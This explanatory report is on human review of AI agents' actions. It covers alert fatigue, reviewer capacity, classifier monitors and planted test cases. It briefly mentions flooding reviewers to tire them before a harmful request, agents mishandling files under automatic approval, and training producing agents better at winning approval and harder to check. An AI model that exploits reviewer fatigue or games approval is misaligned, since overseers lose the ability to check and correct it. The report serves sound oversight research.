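Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have caught all the dangerous ones. Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from a separate test on Anthropic employees' work. Knowing the testers' rate probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because people who refuse only 3% of all prompts can't be wrongly refusing more than that. The rate would matter more for an organisation that tried to make its reviewers suspicious. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

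### Why Anthropic still recommends manual review for production

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers were answering routine prompts about a project they didn't know. An engineer who turns off auto mode for one database migration has already decided that the migration needs attention, and knows what the database is for.

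Some of Anthropic's customers use auto mode in roughly this way. At the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou uses it for all coding but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work, and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own marketing, so their examples show that the arrangement can work, but not how common or effective it is.

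None of these experiments tested an engineer reviewing a rare, important change to a system they run. The higher catch rates in the game and in Yan's study suggest that people do better when they expect a problem, while Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that working on a critical system isn't enough to make them careful. Switching to manual approval removes the classifier, which in Anthropic's experiment caught nearly everything the testers caught and 800 commands they didn't. For a production change, it would be safer to have both the classifier and a person check the command, with either able to stop it.

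## What hospitals, browsers and security teams show about alert fatigue

The experiments with coding agents show that people approve many dangerous commands, but they don't fully explain why. Someone who approves one at the sixtieth prompt may have stopped looking at the prompts, may have decided that they never matter, may not have expected anything dangerous, or may have had too many to read. People use "alert fatigue" for all of these. Research on browser warnings, hospital alarms and X-ray images separates them better, because researchers can sometimes change one thing and leave the rest alone:

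| Cause | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The person no longer looks properly at a familiar warning | Change the warning's appearance but not its meaning |
| Distrust | The person sees the warning but assumes it is false | Change the share of warnings that are real but not their number |
| Rarity | The person looks but expects to find nothing | Change how often real problems occur |
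| Overload | The person has more warnings than they can consider | Change the number of warnings but not the share that are real |

A poor monitor can cause all four. If it raises a hundred false alerts for every nine real ones, the person on duty sees the same message all day, learns that it is usually wrong, rarely encounters a real problem and runs out of time.

### Seeing the same warning again

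Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times. The brain compares a new warning with its memory of earlier ones and, if they match, gives it less attention, without the person deciding to ignore it. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) reproduces the abstract of a brain-scanning experiment in which activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning.

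*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer, scanning 15 volunteers on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, the volunteers saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and another 20 four times with a different look each time, such as a red background or a jiggling animation. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software to separate habituation from tiredness, because tired volunteers would have responded less to the new pictures too.

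Brain activity fell as the warnings repeated. The volunteers' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People can look at a warning and still ignore it, so Vance and colleagues also measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on them. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, and just over a third of these included a risky permission.

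Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Those whose warnings kept changing in appearance also started at 87% but ended at 76%.

Habituation may not explain the whole fall to 55%, because students could also have noticed that installing a risky app did them no harm. But students in both groups could have noticed this, and the researchers assigned the designs at random, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. The gap appeared with only a handful of warnings a day, so an organisation can't assume that an approver who gets five requests a day will keep reading them.

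A familiar box can also hide new content. In an online experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% recognised the change immediately. A coding tool does something similar when it shows forty harmless commands and then a dangerous one in an identical prompt. (The closeness to the 13.6% in Anthropic's study is probably a coincidence.)

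### Warnings that people don't believe

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) came from a Google list that was almost always right. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity. That can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the site incorrectly. The paper cites earlier work that found false certificate warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites.

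| Warning | Firefox users continued | Chrome users continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people ignored the less reliable warning far more often. The warnings also differed in wording and in the threat they described, so reliability may not explain the whole difference.

Users may also ignore warnings because they don't believe them. The share of Chrome users who continued past a malware warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, while the Firefox share barely changed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that Chrome users didn't believe warnings about well-known sites that had accidentally loaded an advert from a malicious address. Firefox blocked the advert without showing a warning.

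Most users in the table heeded five of the six types of warning, which is also evidence that people don't ignore every warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found much lower rates. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue past the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Warnings kept improving after 2013. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) notes that better designs had raised the share of people who heed them, although many users still did not understand the warnings.

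Hospital alarms are much less reliable than Google's list. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false. Nurses in intensive care had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day.

In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before the researchers introduced a manual on handling them, and to 53% afterwards. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without investigating it, responding late, and ignoring it. Nurses who get more false alarms usually get more alarms in total, so it is hard to tell from studies like this whether they respond poorly because they distrust the alarms or because they get too many.

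One explanation is probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as turn out to be real. They would then miss most of the harmful actions that a sensitive monitor flags, and a stricter monitor could prevent more harm even though it catches fewer of them. The first monitor in the earlier example caught 9 of 10 harmful actions but raised 109 alerts. A person who investigated 8% of the alerts at random would, on average, find fewer than one of the 9. With the stricter threshold, the monitor caught 7 harmful actions and raised 17 alerts. The same person would investigate 41% of those and find about three. People don't choose alerts entirely at random, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

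### Problems that people rarely find

People can miss a problem because such problems are rare, even when they look carefully, trust the equipment and have plenty of time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

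People who rarely find anything become more willing to answer "nothing there". They raise fewer false alarms, answer faster and look at fewer of the objects in each picture, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport baggage screening. Some misses are mistakes in the physical response. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that after giving the same answer many times, people can make that movement out of habit and respond too quickly. They can catch some of these mistakes if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

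The effect also appears among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

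The clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should care more about apparently real patients. Interruptions or time pressure in the clinic might still have contributed. But the pattern matches the laboratory work. False alarms also rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, although that difference could be due to chance.

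Evidence from real airports is harder to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners. We can't tell how many of those misses happened because threats are rare without knowing how many of the same items screeners would miss if threats were common.

People who often find common threats can still miss rare ones. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, an approver who often refuses bad deletions might still overlook the first attempt to send data out.

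A recent experiment links the rarity of targets to boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and half for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

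People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, how common the targets were added little to their predictions. They still think rarity probably has some direct effect, because their statistical models often fitted almost equally well. The study also relied on participants' own reports of mind wandering, and the questions may have brought their attention back to the task. If mind wandering matters this much, though, people miss rare problems partly because the work is dull.

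### Too many reminders at once

Alerts can overload people even if every alert is true and looks different. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

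Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. How busy they were over the year, measured by the number of patients or visits, made no difference.

A drop this steep has an odd consequence. Suppose a doctor accepts 30% of reminders when each visit brings only one, and each extra reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted in 100 visits |
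|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 21% | 42 |
| 3 | 14.7% | 44 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 41 |
| 5 | 7.2% | 36 |

If extra reminders cause the drop in acceptance, as the table assumes, then adding another beyond three reduces the total number that the doctor accepts. The median clinician in the study received 3.2. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than adding reminders to anybody's screen, so the drop may have another cause. In contrast, clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that something they didn't measure, such as patients taking many medicines, explains this.

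Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation and found no sign of it. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This seems to contradict the experiments with security warnings, but six reminders are not many. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so a new one may have looked familiar from its first day. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

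Other evidence on overload is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which expert reviewers identified the drug warnings that staff had wrongly dismissed. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of less important warnings shown at the same time. This study is more informative than most hospital research because it counts bad decisions, not just dismissals. But an influential review that Ancker and colleagues also cite found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

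*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't show that the extra alerts caused the difference.

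### How security teams sort their alerts

In a security operations centre, analysts examine alerts from a company's computers and networks, usually after software has sorted them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI methods for this sorting from 2015 to 2026. It divides the work into filtering alerts, ranking them by priority, connecting related ones, and adding context.

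These steps help with different causes of fatigue. If one intrusion sets off alerts on forty machines, connecting the alerts gives the analyst one case to read instead of forty, which reduces both overload and repetition. Ranking alerts determines which ones analysts read when they can't read them all, though it doesn't reduce the number. Context helps with distrust, because analysts who can see why an alert went off have less need to guess whether it matters.

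An accurate alert can still be unimportant. If a company's own testers scan its network for weaknesses, the detector should report the scan, but the analyst doesn't need to act on it. Recording this as a false positive would encourage engineers to make the detector less sensitive, when they should configure it to recognize the planned test. The analyst can dismiss the alert only if the test explains everything the alert reveals, which the hacking test behind OpenAI's June alert did not.

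Alert-sorting software that halves the queue may or may not make the company safer. If it removes only harmless alerts, analysts have more time for the rest. But it could also remove the one alert about a new kind of attack, because its training data contained nothing similar. A useful trial would therefore count the attacks analysts find with and without the software, as well as the alerts it removes.

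### When people are right to ignore an alert

Ancker and colleagues cite research in which clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of alerts from prescribing software. Many of these dismissals are justified. For example, a doctor may dismiss a warning about two drugs knowing that the patient has taken them together for years without trouble, which may not be in the software's records.

Repeated alerts raise the dismissal rate further. In Ancker and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. Clinicians who had dismissed a drug warning the first time dismissed 99.9% of its repeats. Some may have stopped reading, but many had probably made a decision and saw no reason to change it. Clinicians who had accepted a reminder the first time still dismissed 52% of its repeats.

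People who dismiss fewer alerts don't necessarily make better decisions. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug warnings, though both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them. The nurse practitioners may have been more careful or less confident in overruling the software, and nobody checked which decisions were right.

Removing irrelevant alerts can also lower the share that people dismiss without changing anyone's behaviour. At a children's hospital, the share of alerts that pharmacists dismissed fell from 93% to 86% after such a change. Suppose the pharmacists had originally received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital removed 500 that nobody ever accepted, they would still accept 70, and the share they dismissed would fall to 86% even if they read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. Saving them time is worthwhile, but the percentages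 can't show whether they caught more dangerous prescriptions.

Fewer alerts can also leave people without information they need. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained about badly timed and irrelevant alerts, but also about having to search for facts that a good alert would have given them. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerting and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. The 14 positive results suggest that hospitals can do better than turning alerts off.

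### What carries over to approving an agent's actions

Habituation and overload should carry over most directly to permission prompts, because both can occur whatever the prompt is about. Coding tools show similar boxes many times a day, far more often than the students saw permission warnings. Two other browser findings probably apply too. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so the prompt itself should include any fact the approver needs. Extra clicks also seemed to deter few people. Chrome users dismissed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one.

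The rarity effect may be worse for approvers than for radiologists. Radiologists looking for breast cancer know roughly what it looks like, while an approver has to watch for anything harmful. *How did I miss that?* compared searches for specific items with searches for anything in a broad category. When the broad-category items were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific items. Harmful agent actions may also be much rarer than cancers in a screening clinic.

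Approvers have one advantage over people who watch a live display. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so an approver who becomes suspicious can stop and investigate. An engineer watching an agent's live activity may not have time to do this.

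The research on distrust of alarms is harder to apply to permission prompts. A hospital alarm indicates that something is wrong, and it is mistaken if the patient is fine. A permission prompt usually doesn't indicate a problem, so a prompt about a harmless command isn't a false alarm in the same sense. People may still learn from hundreds of harmless prompts that reading them is a waste of time. The research applies more clearly to monitors that page an on-call engineer.

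Hospital override rates may even underestimate the problem with approvals. Fatigue tends to make doctors dismiss the software's warnings, while automation bias, or trusting the software too much, tends to make them accept the warnings. But when an agent asks for permission, both make the approver more likely to say yes.

The biggest difference is what people have to judge. The students in the app study only had to recognise four permissions they had memorised, and volunteers searching for a T could find it by looking at the right part of the screen. An approver has to work out what an action will do. Mitchell and colleagues say this means judging each step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions.

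Restoring attention therefore solves only part of the problem. The varying design in the app study kept people's rejection rate at 76%, but it would help much less if an approver lacked the facts or expertise to recognise a bad action.

That expertise may also fade. A radiologist practises on every mammogram, whereas a developer who has an agent do most of the coding gets less practice at the work they have to check. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

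## How many requests a reviewer can handle, and how to keep review attentive

An organisation that fears missing a dangerous action will usually send more requests to its reviewers. Each extra request gives a reviewer another chance to catch a problem, but leaves less attention for the others. If most of the extra requests are harmless, reviewers may catch fewer dangerous actions than before.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them, and some users had chosen it to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An attacker can also flood reviewers with requests to tire them before a harmful one arrives.

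### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set is deliberately difficult, with disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming. Software scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the others run.

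The reviewers are simulations, not people. Each has a capacity, C, which is the number of requests they can review perfectly. After that, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%:

catch rate after ℓ requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th on.

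A dangerous action gets through if the software never sends it to the reviewer, or if the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that reviewers should see:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
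| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about 64% of actions. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline, so it isn't evidence about how real people behave. The 64% figure is also a poor target because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and because two-thirds of the actions in the set need approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary use.

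It is also unclear what counts as a miss. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labelled 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. If real reviewers disagree this much, an organisation has to decide which actions they should refuse before it can measure their accuracy.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which people improve over the first few cases and then tire. The software counts the cases a person has already handled, so it might give the person a hard case early in a session but decide a similar one itself later. In simulations with image-classification tasks, this was more accurate than methods that assume people's performance stays constant. For a dangerous action, waiting for a fresh reviewer would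 probably be safer than letting the software decide because the current reviewer is tired. The model also assumes that people recover fully between sessions, but in Vance and colleagues' experiment, attention to security warnings recovered only partly overnight.

### Finding the best number of requests

Suppose the online shop's agents make several hundred requests a day, ten of them dangerous. Software ranks the requests by risk and sends the riskiest n to a reviewer. The ranking is useful but imperfect:

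dangerous actions in the top n = 10 × (1 − e^(−n/40))

The reviewer's catch rate falls as the daily number of requests rises:

catch rate = 0.8 × e^(−n/100)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and both exponential terms shrink towards zero as n grows. Multiplying the two formulas gives the number of dangerous actions the reviewer can expect to catch:

| Requests reviewed per day (n) | Dangerous actions among them | Catch rate | Expected catches |
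|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 72% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 49% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 29% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 9.9 | 11% | 1.1 |

When the number of requests rises from 50 to 200, the reviewer receives nearly three more dangerous actions but catches fewer than a third as many as at 50.

The best n has a simple formula. Call the 40 in the first equation a, which is smaller when the ranking is better, and the 100 in the second b, which is larger when attention lasts longer. Then:

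best n = a × ln(1 + b/a)

With a = 40 and b = 100, this is about 50. Other values give very different answers:

| Ranking (a) | Attention (b) | Best n | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 10 (better) | 100 | 24 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 400 (lasts longer) | 96 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 25 (fades faster) | 19 | 1.4 |

Making the ranking four times as sharp produces as many catches as making the reviewer's attention last four times as long, but it takes a quarter as many requests. If clearer requests raised the reviewer's starting catch rate from 80% to 90%, expected catches would rise by an eighth and the best n would stay the same.

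The shop has to measure both a and b. If it guesses wrong and sends 50 requests a day to someone whose attention fades as fast as in the last row, that person will catch only 0.8 dangerous actions, about half of what they would catch with 19 requests. To test the ranking, an expert with plenty of time could check a random sample of all the agents' actions, including those that reviewers never see. To test attention, the shop could randomly assign reviewers different numbers of requests and plant the same test cases among them.

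The example assumes that a busy day makes the reviewer less careful with every request, perhaps because they see a long queue and speed up. If they instead become less careful only as the day goes on, the shop can show them the riskiest requests first. Extra low-risk requests at the end would then waste time but wouldn't affect the earlier decisions. This works when requests can wait, but a coding agent's prompts arrive as it works, and the dangerous one may come last.

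Even at the best n, most of the ten dangerous actions go ahead. Nearly three never reach the reviewer, and the reviewer approves almost four of the others. The shop would still need safeguards that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as the limit on deleted rows.

### Reviewing plans and groups of actions

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions. But the reviewer gives up control over the details. If the plan is to "refund customers affected by Tuesday's outage", the reviewer hasn't seen which customers will be refunded or how much. Software can restore some of that control by stopping the agent when it goes outside the approved list or total. Without such a limit, approving a plan is much like granting a broad standing permission.

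Grouping lets the reviewer see the details of many actions at once. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. This is safe only if the changes remain a draft until someone approves them. A reviewer who sees 40 proposed refunds together might notice that six are going to the same bank card, which they would probably miss if the refunds appeared one at a time. But one careless click would release all 40, so the reviewer should be able to remove a suspicious refund without rejecting the rest.

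The closest experimental evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose best prompt explained what an action would do in combination with the agent's earlier steps. It more than halved unsafe approvals compared with a short description, but participants found the work more demanding, with an average workload score of 43.0 instead of 27.3. When the violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same as with a plain chronological log.

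Better prompts also take longer to review. At the median speeds in that experiment, a reviewer can get through about 37 short prompts or 18 of the best ones in ten minutes. If dangerous actions were spread evenly among the requests, the reviewer would catch about a fifth more of them with the short prompts, because they would review more requests. The detailed prompt therefore makes most sense when software can pick out the riskiest requests.

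### Asking the approver for reasons

An approver who has to write something before clicking "approve" must think about the request at least a little. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. For high-stakes actions, they also suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

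Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment with 199 people in which requirements of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI advice, while explanations did not. The experiment concerned advice rather than approval of an agent's actions, so the benefit may differ for permission prompts. Jarmak recommends such requirements only where careless approval is both likely and serious, with an emergency bypass that someone must justify and follow up.

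Typing a response takes longer than clicking, and reviewers may dislike the extra effort. Typing can also become automatic, so that a reviewer who enters "looks fine" fifty times a day is slower than one who clicks but no more attentive.

A question with a checkable answer is harder to answer out of habit. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect before showing them. The employee approving the shop's deletion of inactive accounts would have typed "about 4,000". Software could compare that with the 60,000 rows the command matched and stop the deletion, even if the employee never noticed the mistake.

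Making people wait before they answer seems to help less. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such a delay did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

### Rotation and workload limits

Reviewers may become less careful over months as well as over an afternoon. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code changes, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

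Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved during those months, and better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

They recommend rotating reviewers, so that no one reviews too large a share of the agents' work, and taking a second look at any long run of approvals by one person. They didn't test either measure. Rotation can also bring in reviewers who know less about the work. Someone new to the shop's database, for example, might not know that telephone customers have no login date. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would give them a break from reviewing and keep up the skills they need for it.

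A workload limit on decisions per person can be based on how long it takes to do the work properly. Google's guidance for its on-call engineers sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because investigating, fixing and writing up an incident takes about six hours on average. The same method can be used for permission prompts, though the limit would be different because prompts take seconds.

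*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If requests exceed that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

Without such a rule, the queue can grow indefinitely. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) simulates a data-sharing network whose participants submit drafts for approval. A stricter automatic check raised the share of drafts sent to people from 37% to 71%. Three approvers could then keep up with 200 participants, but with 500 the backlog never stopped growing. Even at the lowest submission rate simulated, the network needed one approver for every 100 to 138 participants. Real approvers might clear the backlog by reading less, which wouldn't solve the problem.

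### Planting known test cases

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners find out afterwards that the threat was artificial. This gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and shows the airport who is missing threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

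Planted cases can also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. In another round, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered throughout or in one block. Students found more of the ordinary Ts in that round, without a significant rise in false alarms, and searched about 8% longer before deciding there was no T.

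Further experiments suggest that the planted cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback wasn't essential. When students looked for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. An organisation that plants only database deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting deletions but not data leaks. It would do better to vary the tests and base them on its own near-misses.

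The tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge 600 planted images from their airport. The screeners considered 34% of the images flawed or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The airport's average detection rate for planted images was 88%, but screeners may have caught some of them because they looked fake. Reviewers could recognize a planted approval request in the same way, perhaps because it names a customer who doesn't exist or arrives at the same time every morning.

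Planted requests take up reviewers' time and may delay real work. They are also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed test to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn, however, that managers could use the same data to judge employees' performance, and that people may start focusing on their test scores rather than on careful review. Telling reviewers that tests occur, but not when, would at least avoid deceiving them about the practice.

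### Supporting reviewers or replacing most prompts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the abilities users need to oversee them. While pursuing their own task, users have to judge the agent's accuracy and safety from a record that is too long and moves too fast to follow. Users who hand over more of the work also lose practice and stop following the details, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation.

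They add that training could make this worse, because developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their answers could produce agents that are better at getting approval and harder to check.

Their remedy is to design agents and jobs around the reviewer. Besides the measures above, they propose regular practice without AI, training reviewers to recognise their own fatigue, and enforced breaks. They would also bar people from giving approvals they benefit from, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful review.

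They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan while it acts. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that tired people may not read explanations, which can also increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

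The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from people's accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues also haven't tested their proposals together.

The opposing case is that software should review most actions because it reviews them better and doesn't get tired. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic gate, with no person involved. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

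Human review is also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's AI customer-service agent. In that estimate, human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and use of the AI model made up 20% to 25%.

The prompts also do not necessarily preserve the user's control. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Removing a prompt that people approve by reflex does little to reduce real oversight.

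Both sides would remove many prompts. Mitchell and colleagues want software to check whatever doesn't need human judgement, so that people can save their attention for what does. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes a similar division for software engineering, in which agents handle routine triage and people handle disputed or consequential cases. It warns, however, that people then get little practice for the difficult cases left to them.

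The main disagreement is about how well people will handle the requests a classifier leaves for them. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten dangerous ones, and a classifier approves 950 harmless requests and blocks eight dangerous ones. The reviewer sees the other 42, of which two are dangerous. Dangerous requests now make up about 5% of what the reviewer sees instead of 1%, which should make the reviewer more alert. But these two are the ones the classifier couldn't recognise, and the reviewer no longer gets practice from seeing the easier ones.

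Some evidence suggests that selective review can work. Jarmak cites an experiment on detecting covert misbehaviour by agents, in which sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged improved the detection rate by about 15% at a 1% false-positive rate. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers keep their skills over months of seeing so few cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, which keeps them in practice but loses some efficiency.

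### Measuring whether a checkpoint works

Suppose the shop's reviewers handled 1,000 real requests and 20 planted ones last month. They caught 12 of the planted requests, or 60%. They also refused or changed 30 real requests, and a later check found that six of those would have done harm.

If the planted cases were as hard as the real ones, six catches at a rate of 60% imply that the reviewers received about ten harmful requests and probably approved around four of them. If the shop has discovered only one of those, it should look for the others. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, though. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the reviewers may have missed between about two and ten requests.

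The number of decisions changed shows whether review affects anything, provided that the shop counts corrections as well as refusals. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting details such as the period it covers. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat a serious error every time if it worked alone. The shop should also record what the reviewer changed, because fixing a spelling mistake matters less than fixing the destination of a payment.

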